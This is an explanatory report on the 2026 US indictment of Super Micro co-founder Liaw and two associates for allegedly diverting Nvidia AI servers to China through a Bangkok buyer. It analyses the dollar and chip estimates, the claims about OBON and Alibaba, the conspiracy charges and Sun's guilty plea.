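| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million worth of servers go to China | Prosecutors' figure |
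| August 2025 | Sun and Chang stage dummy servers for a stricter Super Micro audit, and Sun reports the result to Liaw | Text messages, photographs |
| August 2025 | A broker sends Liaw news of smuggling arrests | Text message and emoji reply |
| December 2025 | Sun and Broker-1 relabel dummy servers, and Sun meets a Commerce Department officer as "Michael" | Surveillance video for the relabeling |
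| March 17, 2026 | Prosecutors file the indictment under seal | Court record |
| March 19, 2026 | The court unseals the indictment, and agents arrest Liaw and Sun in California while Chang remains at large | Court record, Department of Justice announcement |

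## What does the figure of $2.5 billion measure?

The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 allegedly paid Super Micro for servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not claim that all of those servers went to China. The only figure they have given for servers that did is "at least approximately $510 million", which covers a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

News reports often merge the two. Semafor's *Super Micro co-founder arrested over chip smuggling operation to China* (2026) says Liaw allegedly helped smuggle $2.5 billion worth of high-end semiconductors. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* says the three men allegedly shipped $2.5 billion worth of servers. Semafor's article also describes the servers as chips. The price of a server includes its memory, ordinary processors, cooling and Super Micro's profit, so the AI chips alone cost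 less than $2.5 billion.

Officials added to the confusion. In the Department of Justice release, one FBI official says the men conspired to sell "billions of dollars' worth" of servers to buyers in China, and another says they diverted "hundreds of servers". "Hundreds" is probably too low, because if fewer than 1,000 servers made up the $510 million, they cost more than half a million dollars each on average, well above the prices in similar cases. In the version from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the second official says "significant quantities" instead.

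### How much allegedly went to China?

The indictment goes beyond the $510 million but gives no other sum. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), it says that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers, and that "most of the servers it ordered at the direction of the defendants" went to China through brokers. Prosecutors also say Company-1 made the $2.5 billion in purchases at the defendants' direction, so both statements seem to cover the same servers.

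If "most" applies to the servers' value as well as their number, prosecutors are alleging that more than half, or over $1.25 billion worth, went to China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion in its calculations. Prosecutors have not said what happened to the rest of the servers. Company-1 may have kept some, or investigators may have been unable to trace them.

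The $510 million is a minimum that covers only about three weeks and only servers assembled in the United States, although Super Micro also builds them abroad. Prosecutors may have chosen this batch because their records for it are the most complete. The servers' American origin also fits one of the charges, conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States.

It is unclear whether the servers went to China within those three weeks. The Department of Justice says they "were diverted to China" between late April and mid-May. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* says that Super Micro sold them to Company-1 in that period and that they then went to China, possibly after mid-May. The timing matters to the defense because a buyer that held the servers for some months could more easily claim to have changed its plans.

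Sun's guilty plea does not settle either figure. The Indian Express, in its report on the plea, gives no dollar amount that he admitted.

Chinese customers probably paid more than either figure. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, and lists one case where equipment bought for about $50 million sold for about $103 million. At those prices, the spring batch alone would have brought in roughly $765 million to $1 billion.

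### How many chips is that?

The prosecutors' announcement doesn't give the number of chips, so any estimate has to start from a price. The September 2026 indictment of another Californian, Greg Lui, cites a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips for a total of about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. That is about $281,000 per server.

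At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers. With eight chips in each, they would contain about 71,000 chips. The $510 million batch would be about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips.

The Los Angeles Times does not say how many chips each of the 27 servers held, but eight is much more likely than four. With eight, Lui would have paid about $35,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, paid about $34,000 per chip, based on Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI that it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. With four chips per server, Lui would have paid about twice as much per chip as Megaspeed.

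The type of chip is a bigger source of error. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* says the spring batch included B200 and H200 chips, which are newer than the H100 and normally cost more, so an estimate based on the H100's price may be too high. Raising the assumed price to $400,000 per server to allow for this lowers the estimate to 50,000 chips.

Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. For that many chips, $2.5 billion works out to only $250,000 per server, which seems low if half of the servers contained Nvidia's most expensive chips. But a customer spending billions may get a discount, and Megaspeed also paid a low average price even though many of its chips were Blackwells.

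| Price per server | Where the price comes from | $2.5 billion buys | $510 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Epoch AI's estimate for this case | 10,000 servers, 80,000 chips | 2,040 servers, 16,300 chips |
| $271,000 | Megaspeed's imports | 9,200 servers, 74,000 chips | 1,900 servers, 15,100 chips |
| $281,000 | The order in the Lui indictment | 8,900 servers, 71,000 chips | 1,800 servers, 14,500 chips |
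| $400,000 | Assumed price for a mix with many B200s | 6,250 servers, 50,000 chips | 1,275 servers, 10,200 chips |

Electricity use provides a rough check that does not depend on price. US officials say that the buyer, which Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* names as the Bangkok company OBON, lacked the 100 megawatts of data center space it would have needed for its servers. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and one with eight B200 chips draws about 14. So 100 megawatts could run about 10,000 H100 servers (80,000 chips) or 7,000 B200 servers (57,000 chips). Cooling also uses power, so both numbers would be somewhat lower. This range fits the table, though officials may have calculated the 100 megawatts from the number of servers.

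Sun's report on the August 2025 audit, which covered 2,107 units, is harder to reconcile with the $2.5 billion figure. If these units were supposed to be AI servers, the auditors saw between a fifth and a third of what Company-1 bought in the two years. The audit may have covered only some of the purchases, and new orders followed within days, so part of the $2.5 billion came later. Neither explanation is certain to account for the gap.

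Company-1 bought an estimated 50,000 to 80,000 chips. If "most" of them went to China, that could be anywhere from about 25,000 to nearly 80,000 chips. For the spring of 2025 alone, the figure is roughly 10,000 to 16,000. These estimates all assume that Company-1 spent the money almost entirely on AI servers.

### A twentieth of Super Micro's revenue

The Wire China calculated that Company-1's $2.5 billion was a twentieth of Super Micro's revenue, which would put that revenue at about $50 billion over the two years.

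That share doesn't show how quickly Company-1's purchases grew. If the $99.7 million in early revenue from Company-1 covers all of fiscal 2024, as Fortune (2026) reports, about $2.4 billion of the purchases came in the following 18 months, an average of around $31 million a week. The spring batch was $510 million in about three weeks, or around $170 million a week. This jump is consistent with Liaw's texts urging Company-1 to take deliveries before the rules changed on May 13.

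Super Micro was also growing quickly. Its chief executive told investors revenue could reach $40 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2026, and called the target "conservative", according to Fortune (2026). Company-1's average of $1.25 billion a year would be about 3% of that. Super Micro could afford to lose such a customer, and it has said the case had no impact on its operations.

Super Micro's shares closed at $30.73 on the day of the arrests and fell 30% the next day, to about $21.60, according to CRN. That drop is far more than the loss of one customer would explain, so shareholders were presumably also worried about penalties, or about whether Nvidia would go on supplying the company.

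### How much of all smuggling is this?

Estimates of total smuggling usually count computing power rather than chips, because a B200 can do much more than an H100. The common unit is the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200 is worth about two and a half H100s. Its estimate of 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case comes to about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

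Epoch AI added up the chips in every publicly alleged smuggling case in 2024 and 2025 and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case makes up about half of that. Without it, the documented evidence of large-scale smuggling would depend heavily on the Megaspeed case, in which Bloomberg's reporting suggests that tens of thousands of chips are missing from the company's data centers.

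Journalists and investigators miss many shipments, so Epoch AI also estimated the total by two methods. For the first, it took the known cases, discounted them for allegations that may be false, and scaled them up, assuming that roughly a quarter of smuggling is discovered. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each one probably sells. Epoch AI combined the results into a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

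On the median estimate, the Super Micro case would be about a fifth of all smuggling if every server went to China, and about a tenth if half did. These shares depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80%, and nobody can directly measure how many smugglers go unnoticed. The group based its choice partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

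The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). Server listings that gave a quantity offered about 1,200 chips on average, and listings for separate chips offered about 400. Together, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may advertise the same servers.

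CNAS put the total for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These results are fairly close to Epoch AI's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as its starting point, and Epoch AI took much of its market method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or the size of their sales, the other two estimates probably contain the same mistake.

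US officials think that China has smuggled at least 115,000 Nvidia chips, according to Engadget, citing Bloomberg. This is consistent with all three estimates, and the Super Micro case could be either a large or a modest part of the total.

### What could a Chinese developer do with them?

Even the smallest of these quantities is enough to train a capable AI model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which are H100s with slower connections between chips. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A developer with 14,500 H100s in one place could repeat that run in about eight days, if the larger group of chips worked as efficiently. This estimate excludes earlier experiments, which also use a lot of computing power. Developers also now train larger models.

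The servers would also have been far better value than the chips China could buy legally at the time. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the US rules, and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Company-1's $2.5 billion bought nearly two thirds as many H100-equivalents. This measure is based on the number of operations a chip can perform, so it slightly understates how well the H20 runs finished models, which also depends on its fast memory. For training, though, the gap is real and helps explain why buyers would pay a smuggler's markup.

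Nvidia told Bloomberg that Huawei's progress had removed Chinese companies' need for smuggled chips, Engadget reports. But Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, and the high resale prices suggest that buyers disagree. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost, so smuggled servers save them time and money, but few projects would be impossible without them.

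The B200s may be the most valuable part of the alleged shipments, because the US is still very unlikely to license them for China. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200, which is weaker than the B200, was the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for sale there.

The servers could not have closed the gap with the largest American developers. Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about what the American company xAI alone had at the end of 2025. Company-1's purchases would be about a fifth of that. American companies are also building data centers that use a gigawatt of power or more, at least ten times the 100 megawatts that Company-1's servers would have needed.

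The world's new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, so a batch of servers from the spring of 2025 was about a quarter as large, relative to new supply, by the autumn of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it ships as much computing power in a week as Company-1 allegedly bought in two years.

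The quantity looks more important when compared with China's own supply. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total computing power, so that total is around 2 million H100-equivalents. Company-1's servers would be about 7% of the total if they all went to China. The spring batch would be a little over 1%.

Smuggled servers are also harder to use than legal ones. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so owners have to find spare parts and fix faults themselves. AI chips fail fairly often when thousands run for weeks. Training a large model requires fast networking equipment to connect the servers, and prosecutors have not said whether Company-1 bought any.

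How much the servers helped any one developer depends mainly on how the brokers divided them. A company that received the whole spring batch could have trained a large model with it. If the brokers split the batch among dozens of buyers, the servers would have been more useful for smaller models, or for answering users' questions with existing models.

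## Where did the servers go?

The March 2026 indictment does not name Company-1 or anyone in China who received its servers. US prosecutors usually leave out the names of companies they have not charged, because those companies cannot answer the accusation in court. Nearly everything the public knows about the buyers therefore comes from journalists, whose most important claims rest on anonymous sources.

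### Is Company-1 a firm in Bangkok?

Only Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 and an alleged recipient of the servers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON Corp. of Bangkok, and that some of the servers allegedly went to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Bloomberg does not say how many people it spoke to or whether they had seen the evidence. The prosecutors and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security declined to comment, and at the time neither had publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of anything.

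Bloomberg's one check on its sources was to compare the indictment's account of Company-1 with commercial records of OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers. Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024, and OBON's imports fell steeply at about that time. They recovered in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and slowed again before the August audit.

The spring peak is weak evidence, since any Thai buyer had a reason to import before the worldwide license requirement was due to start in mid-May. The fall in October 2024 is stronger evidence because Super Micro's pause applied to one customer. Several days after the August 2025 audit, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and that request was still in force in March 2026. If OBON is Company-1, the records should show that its imports from Super Micro practically stopped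 that autumn, but Bloomberg does not report whether they did.

OBON itself does not appear to have answered. Bloomberg's reporters found its only listed phone number disconnected and got no reply to an email. At its official address, a member of the building's staff confirmed that OBON employees worked there but would not let a Bloomberg reporter in. Reuters could not reach the company either. Isriya Paireepairit, a Thai member of parliament for the People's Party, said in May that OBON had stayed silent and denied nothing, according to MGR Online's *Siam.AI Cloud คือใคร*. Silence is not an admission, and lawyers often advise companies in this position to say nothing.

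Other news organizations have been slower to use the name. In late November, the Hindustan Times still described the buyer as an unidentified company in Southeast Asia. OBON is probably Company-1, judging mainly by the import records, but no public court document has confirmed it.

### What was OBON?

OBON was little known outside the technology industry until it announced a large project in May 2024. OneAsia (2024), a data center operator, said that OBON would install Nvidia H100 servers at its site in northern Bangkok and use them to launch a cloud service called Siam AI. Its customers were to include government bodies, hospitals and universities. Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, then OBON's chief executive, put the planned investment at more than $300 million.

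According to the announcement, OBON planned several "4K" clusters, each with 16,000 petaFLOPS, or 16 million trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 4 petaFLOPS at the precision OneAsia used, so each cluster would be equivalent to roughly 4,000 H100s, or 500 servers. A cluster of that size would have drawn around 5 megawatts and, at the H100 server price in the Lui indictment, cost about $140 million.

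So $300 million would have paid for about two clusters. Company-1 allegedly spent more than eight times as much on servers, which US officials say would have needed 100 megawatts to run. If OBON is Company-1, its orders were far larger than the project it had announced.

The cluster size may also help explain the "512 x B200" in Liaw's January 2025 text. A cluster of 512 eight-chip servers contains 4,096 chips, which engineers would normally call 4K. Liaw may therefore have meant 512 servers rather than 512 chips, which would make the order look more like one for a real data center.

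OBON's connection to Thailand's national AI program ran mainly through Siam AI. The service's company was founded on January 15, 2024, with registered capital of 695 million baht, or about $22 million. Siam AI became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in Thailand and promoted itself as a provider of "sovereign" AI, meaning Thailand would keep control of its own data and computing equipment. In December 2024 it hosted Jensen Huang at an event in Bangkok. The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) calls OBON itself a public partner of Thailand's National AI Strategy, but Bloomberg describes OBON's role more narrowly, as the company that created Siam AI.

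Ratanaphon, a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, runs Siam AI. He told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI and could not comment on what OBON had done. He also said that Siam AI was not involved and that it imported GPUs for its own use. But in a May 2024 announcement, nearly four months after Siam AI's incorporation, OneAsia still called him OBON's chief executive and listed Siam AI's website for more information about OBON. He may have meant that he left when the cloud service launched, not when the company was founded.

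OBON's ownership is also in dispute. Isriya said that Ratanaphon's wife and father now own it. MGR Online reports this but also lists OBON among the companies in which Ratanaphon himself holds shares. Thailand's company register should show which account is right. Neither would show that he or his relatives knew of any smuggling, and US authorities have not accused any of them.

Siam AI responded to Bloomberg's report the next day, May 9. Reuters' *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China* quotes the company as saying it "has not engaged in the export of AI servers to China". The company added that it was not a defendant and would cooperate fully with US investigators, according to the full text published by The Thaiger (2026). It said it did not speak for OBON or share an office with it. Bloomberg's reporter had found Siam AI, but not OBON, on the lobby directory at OBON's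 official address. Both accounts can be true, since the building has seven floors and the companies could rent separate rooms.

One person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that OBON was among several companies that supplied Siam AI with servers in Thailand. If so, some of the servers OBON bought may have stayed in the country, which would fit the indictment's allegation that "most" of the servers went to China.

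In January 2025, Ratanaphon said he hoped Siam AI would install servers worth more than 70 billion baht (about $2.2 billion) for customers that year, according to MGR Online. That is close to the total that Company-1 allegedly spent over two years. Liaw's lawyers could cite plans like this to argue that a salesman had reason to believe the Thai demand was real. But servers installed in Thai data centers would be easy to find, and nobody has publicly shown where more than a small part of the servers could be.

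### The claim about Alibaba

Bloomberg's sources were vaguer about Alibaba than about OBON. They called Alibaba one of the final customers, but the report gives no number of servers, delivery date or data center, and doesn't name the others.

Alibaba denies any part in the alleged smuggling. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company has no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or any broker mentioned in the indictment, and that it does not use banned Nvidia chips "at our data centers" and never has. Alibaba gave Reuters a similar statement.

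The denial about data centers came later than the rest. In the first version of their Bloomberg report, *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, Hawkins and Lindberg wrote that the spokesperson did not directly answer whether Alibaba used or had ever used banned chips in China. A company with many data centers might need time to check before making such a broad statement.

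The most important part of Alibaba's denial is the late addition about its data centers. The first part, that it has no relationship with the firms in the indictment, could be true even if Alibaba had bought some of the servers through several layers of brokers. A false statement about its data centers would be much riskier, because investigators could disprove it by finding a single server there.

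It does not cover chips in data centers that belong to other companies. Alibaba is known to rent computing power abroad, which US law has generally allowed, and the Hindustan Times reports that the company could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia remotely. In late 2025, Alibaba executives and Huang visited a Malaysian data center where Megaspeed engineers were working with Blackwell chips, according to one unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. None of this is evidence that Alibaba received smuggled servers, and if anything, a company has less need to smuggle the best chips when it can rent them legally.

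The Financial Times also looked into Alibaba's links to chip smuggling through Megaspeed. It found no evidence that Alibaba or Tencent was directly involved, according to a Hungarian summary, Portfolio's *Leleplezték a titkos szervezetet* (2026). But Megaspeed's servers came from a different manufacturer, so this finding does not settle whether Alibaba received servers from OBON.

The table grades each claim by who made it.

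| Claim | Source | Support or reply |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers | Court document | Bank and shipping records should show the total |
| Most of them went to China | Court document | Liaw denies the charges, Sun has pleaded guilty |
| Company-1 is OBON | Unnamed people | Import records fit, no public reply from OBON found |
| OBON planned and launched Siam AI's cloud service | Named people, in a company announcement | Ratanaphon says he has since left OBON |
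| Ratanaphon's wife and father own OBON | Named member of parliament | A Thai news report also lists Ratanaphon as a shareholder |
| OBON supplied servers to Siam AI | One unnamed person | Siam AI says it imports GPUs for its own use |
| Some of the servers went to Alibaba | Unnamed people | Alibaba denies it |

Bloomberg apparently relied on the same people for both OBON and Alibaba. If they were right about OBON, they presumably knew something about the investigation, which makes their claim about Alibaba somewhat more credible. But investigators can use Super Micro's invoices to establish who bought the servers. Finding out who received them in China is much harder, because American officials cannot search a Chinese data center. The sources could therefore easily be right about OBON and wrong about Alibaba.

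### What has Thailand done?

A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment on Bloomberg's report. The Nation reported that the country's Board of Investment, which promotes and approves investment projects, then announced a partnership with the Customs Department to stop smugglers from using Thailand as a route to China. The newspaper also reported tighter investment rules and customs checks. It referred only to "certain firms" and called the suspicions about them unconfirmed.

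To learn where OBON's servers went, customs officers would have to look at the company's past imports rather than future shipments. They could ask to see the machines or their export papers. Malaysia has begun something similar in the Megaspeed case. Its trade ministry said in November that it was working with customs to find out whether AI chips imported by Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had been sent on, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*.

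Thailand has a commercial reason to resolve the matter because it has attracted billions of dollars in data center investment, including from TikTok, Microsoft and Google. According to Bloomberg, Washington had planned or considered chip controls on Thailand three times without going ahead. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Washington then imposed a license requirement on November 19, 2026. A week later, Nvidia told Dell and Super Micro to suspend deliveries of its advanced AI servers to Thailand and its neighbors, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The suspension also affects Thai buyers who had no part in the suspected smuggling.

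### Traces of the chips inside China

Plenty of evidence shows that restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. To connect any of them to Company-1, investigators would need something like a serial number from a server found there that matched Super Micro's shipping records. Prosecutors have not published such a match.

The closest public trace comes from a Chinese company, the parent of an official Nvidia partner. It told the authorities in Beijing that it had obtained Super Micro servers containing banned Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg. These servers were the same make as those allegedly smuggled, but Bloomberg does not link them to OBON or say where they were installed.

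Even knowing that Super Micro made a server does little to link it to this case, because the company's customers and staff feature in other cases. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the smuggling of 74 Blackwell servers, worth nearly $40 million, to China. The Business Times reports that prosecutors accused the group of working with an Nvidia employee and Super Micro staff. The shipments went by sea, by air and by truck from Hong Kong.

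Chinese documents show demand on a larger scale. Reuters reviewed more than 150 of them, including procurement notices and construction contracts, and found plans and facilities worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America. That sum includes buildings and power supply. Bloomberg found that operators in western China were building dozens of data centers with room for 115,000 restricted chips, Engadget reports. These plans show what the operators hoped to obtain, and some of the chips may never have arrived.

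One recent purchase is much better documented. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. The university has close ties to the Chinese military and is on a US export blacklist. Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation* names the seller as Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a Chinese company. The first licensed H200s had reached China by then, so these two may not have been smuggled, even though the university was not supposed to have them.

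A social media post is usually weaker evidence. The Wire China opens its article on Super Micro and Company-1 with a November 2024 post by Su Di, the founder of a Beijing startup incubator called Garage Cafe. Company-1 had been buying servers for months by then, so the timing is consistent with a connection. But a picture of a chip rarely reveals who sold it, and prosecutors do not mention Su in their announcement of the charges.

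Other large sums in the news come from the Megaspeed case. Business Today reports that Shanghai Century Litong, a company linked to Megaspeed's former head, allegedly helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth $7.5 billion into China. Megaspeed bought its hardware from Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to Portfolio, so those chips cannot be the ones in Company-1's Super Micro servers.

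Sales on the Chinese black market in the spring and summer of 2025 fit better. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 that April, and over the next three months sellers in China sold at least $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Financial Times figures cited by Portfolio. At the markups Epoch AI estimates, Company-1's alleged spring batch would have sold for between $765 million and $1 billion. Company-1's servers could therefore have made up much of those sales, but only the timing and value connect them.

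## What must prosecutors prove, and how does Liaw answer?

Prosecutors can convict Liaw without tracing any servers to a data center in China, because all three charges in the March indictment are conspiracies. A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and it can be criminal even if the plan fails. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged a Chinese citizen and two Americans with conspiring to smuggle AI technology after they allegedly tried to order hundreds of servers in the names of Thai companies. Two of the orders the department describes, from October 2023 and April 2024, fell through.

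The alleged shipments still matter as evidence, because jurors are more likely to believe that people agreed to send servers to China if they hear that the servers went there. But the main question at Liaw's trial will be whether he joined such an agreement and knew what it was for. To convict him, all 12 jurors would have to find both beyond a reasonable doubt.

### The three charges

The maximum terms below come from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

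| Charge | Maximum prison term | What prosecutors must show | Alleged facts that bear on it most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years | Liaw willfully agreed with someone to send the servers to China without a license | Encrypted messages about quantities and destinations in China |
| Conspiracy to smuggle goods from the United States | 5 years | He agreed to send goods out of the country illegally, and a member of the group took a step toward doing so | The $510 million batch of American-assembled servers |
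| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | 5 years | He agreed to hinder a government agency by deceit, and a member of the group took a step toward doing so | False end-user records, dummy servers shown to a Commerce Department officer |

*Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) gives Liaw's maximum sentence as 20 years, but that counts only the most serious charge. In theory, Judge Edgardo Ramos could make him serve the three terms one after another, for a total of 30 years. Judges usually let terms for closely related crimes run at the same time.

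The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the law behind the license requirement. In a 2020 Justice Department indictment over electronic components, prosecutors in the same district accused two people of having "knowingly and willfully" conspired to break rules issued under the act. Lawyers are most likely to fight over the word "willfully."

A jury can infer an agreement from what people did, even if they never wrote it down or said it aloud. But selling to a customer who later breaks the law does not by itself make the seller a conspirator. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that sold a doctor far more morphine than a small practice could use. It did so partly because morphine was a restricted product and partly because the company had actively encouraged large orders. Prosecutors similarly describe Liaw as an executive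 who kept pressing one customer to buy more of a restricted product. But the wholesaler's conviction also depended on its knowledge of what the doctor was doing, so Liaw's sales pressure would not be enough without proof that he knew the products were going to China.

To act willfully, a defendant generally has to know that the conduct is illegal, but not which rule it breaks. The Supreme Court took this view in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, and courts have generally applied it to exports too. Liaw would struggle to claim that he didn't know about the chip controls, because his January 2025 texts about shipping before May 13 show that he knew when a new license rule would start. It is therefore easier to prove that he knew the law than that he knew where the servers were going.

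If Liaw realized that the servers were very probably going to China and deliberately avoided confirming it, a jury in New York could treat him as having known. Judges call this conscious avoidance. Prosecutors can use it to prove that a defendant knew what a conspiracy was for, but they still need other evidence that he joined it.

The smuggling charge depends more on when the group made its plan. Super Micro's servers first went from the United States to the company's own facilities in Taiwan, which was lawful if they were meant for a buyer in Southeast Asia. If Company-1 found a Chinese customer only after delivery, it would have illegally reexported the servers from Southeast Asia. The first charge covers reexports, but a conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the United States would then be harder to prove. Prosecutors avoid this difficulty by alleging that the orders were for customers in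 China from the start.

Prosecutors can base the fraud charge on an agreement to use deceit to interfere with the Commerce Department's work, which includes deciding who gets a license and checking where exports go. They do not have to show that the government lost money. The December 2025 inspection fits this charge best, but it is also the part of the case with the least published evidence against Liaw.

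Liaw's link to the August 2025 audit is better documented, because Sun texted him the result. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun took photos and videos of the staged servers to the absent auditor, which would explain why the group needed the dummies. But the auditor worked for Super Micro, and deceiving a private company is not the same as defrauding the United States. Prosecutors would have to argue that the group misled the company to keep the truth from the government as well. They allege that the defendants used encrypted messages to discuss hiding the scheme from US authorities.

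A conspirator does not have to know every detail of the plan, so Liaw could be guilty of the fraud charge without knowing about the December inspection if he had already agreed to deceive export officials in other ways. The jury will decide each charge separately, so it could convict him of one and acquit him of another.

### What has Liaw said?

Liaw pleaded not guilty in Manhattan on April 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported. He has given almost no other public answer to the charges. By pleading not guilty, he denied every charge without committing to any version of events, and prosecutors still have the burden of proof. He does not have to testify or explain his texts, and jurors may not treat his silence as a sign of guilt.

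His lawyer did not respond to Gerut in August or immediately answer a request for comment on Sun's plea in October, according to The Indian Express. Defense lawyers often first reveal their arguments in motions to dismiss charges or exclude evidence, but press coverage of the hearings describes no such motion. His messages could have innocent explanations, such as a salesman's hurry to beat a deadline, but neither he nor his lawyer has offered those explanations in public.

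Liaw is unlikely to get much help from the company he co-founded. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the people charged deceived Super Micro too, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. To argue that his superiors knew about and approved what he did, Liaw would have to contradict Liang. This would also be risky, because a boss's approval does not replace an export license.

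Liaw is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. He would owe the court that money if he failed to return, but it was only about 1% of the value of his Super Micro shares when agents arrested him. That may not be much of a deterrent, so the judge presumably also relied on his ties to California, where he lived and had worked for decades.

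The court released Liaw on the day of his arrest, while Sun stayed in custody awaiting a hearing, Scannell reported. Sun's lawyer was still negotiating bail terms in April. Bail depends largely on whether a defendant is likely to flee or endanger anyone, and a court may worry more about a foreign citizen leaving the country, so the difference does not show that the evidence against Sun was stronger.

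### Why did the trial move to March 2027?

The court first scheduled Liaw's trial for November 2, 2026. At a hearing on June 10, his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, an order to hand over documents. The lawyer said the company's response could include documents material to the defense, and the trial moved to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld. In August, Gerut also reported a March trial. Some later articles, including one by Tom's Hardware in October, still gave the November date.

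The lawyer's request makes sense under federal disclosure rules. Prosecutors must let the defense inspect documents the government holds that are material to preparing its case, and must turn over evidence that favors the defendant. But they can't share Super Micro's internal records until they have them. A November trial might have started before either side had read everything.

The subpoena covers documents related to Liaw and others named in the indictment. These might include emails about the compliance holds on Company-1's orders, which could show whether Liaw lied to get the holds lifted or only asked what was causing the delay. His lawyer has not said which documents might help. The records could also strengthen the prosecution's case, so the request for more time does not mean the defense expects to find proof of innocence.

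The subpoena came after prosecutors had charged Liaw, which suggests that they were considering further charges against him or somebody else. Prosecutors are not allowed to use a grand jury mainly to collect evidence for charges they have already brought, but they can use one to investigate other crimes or other people.

In November, the same Manhattan office was still investigating whether Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, or entities linked to her helped smuggle Super Micro products to China, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. The newspaper's source did not say whether this inquiry is connected to Liaw's case, and the inquiry may end without charges. If prosecutors add charges or defendants to Liaw's case, the lawyers could ask for more time and the trial could move again.

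### What does Sun's guilty plea show?

Sun also pleaded not guilty on April 1. On October 8, less than four weeks before the original trial date, he pleaded guilty to the three charges announced in March and to a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. It is unclear whether Liaw now faces the fourth charge too. Prosecutors can add a charge to an existing indictment, but a defendant making a deal can also agree to a new charge that applies only to him.

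Constantin reported that the plea was part of an agreement with prosecutors and that Sun's lawyer declined to comment on it. The most important unknown is whether Sun agreed to cooperate, which could mean testifying against Liaw. Many plea deals involve no cooperation, and prosecutors have not disclosed any in this one.

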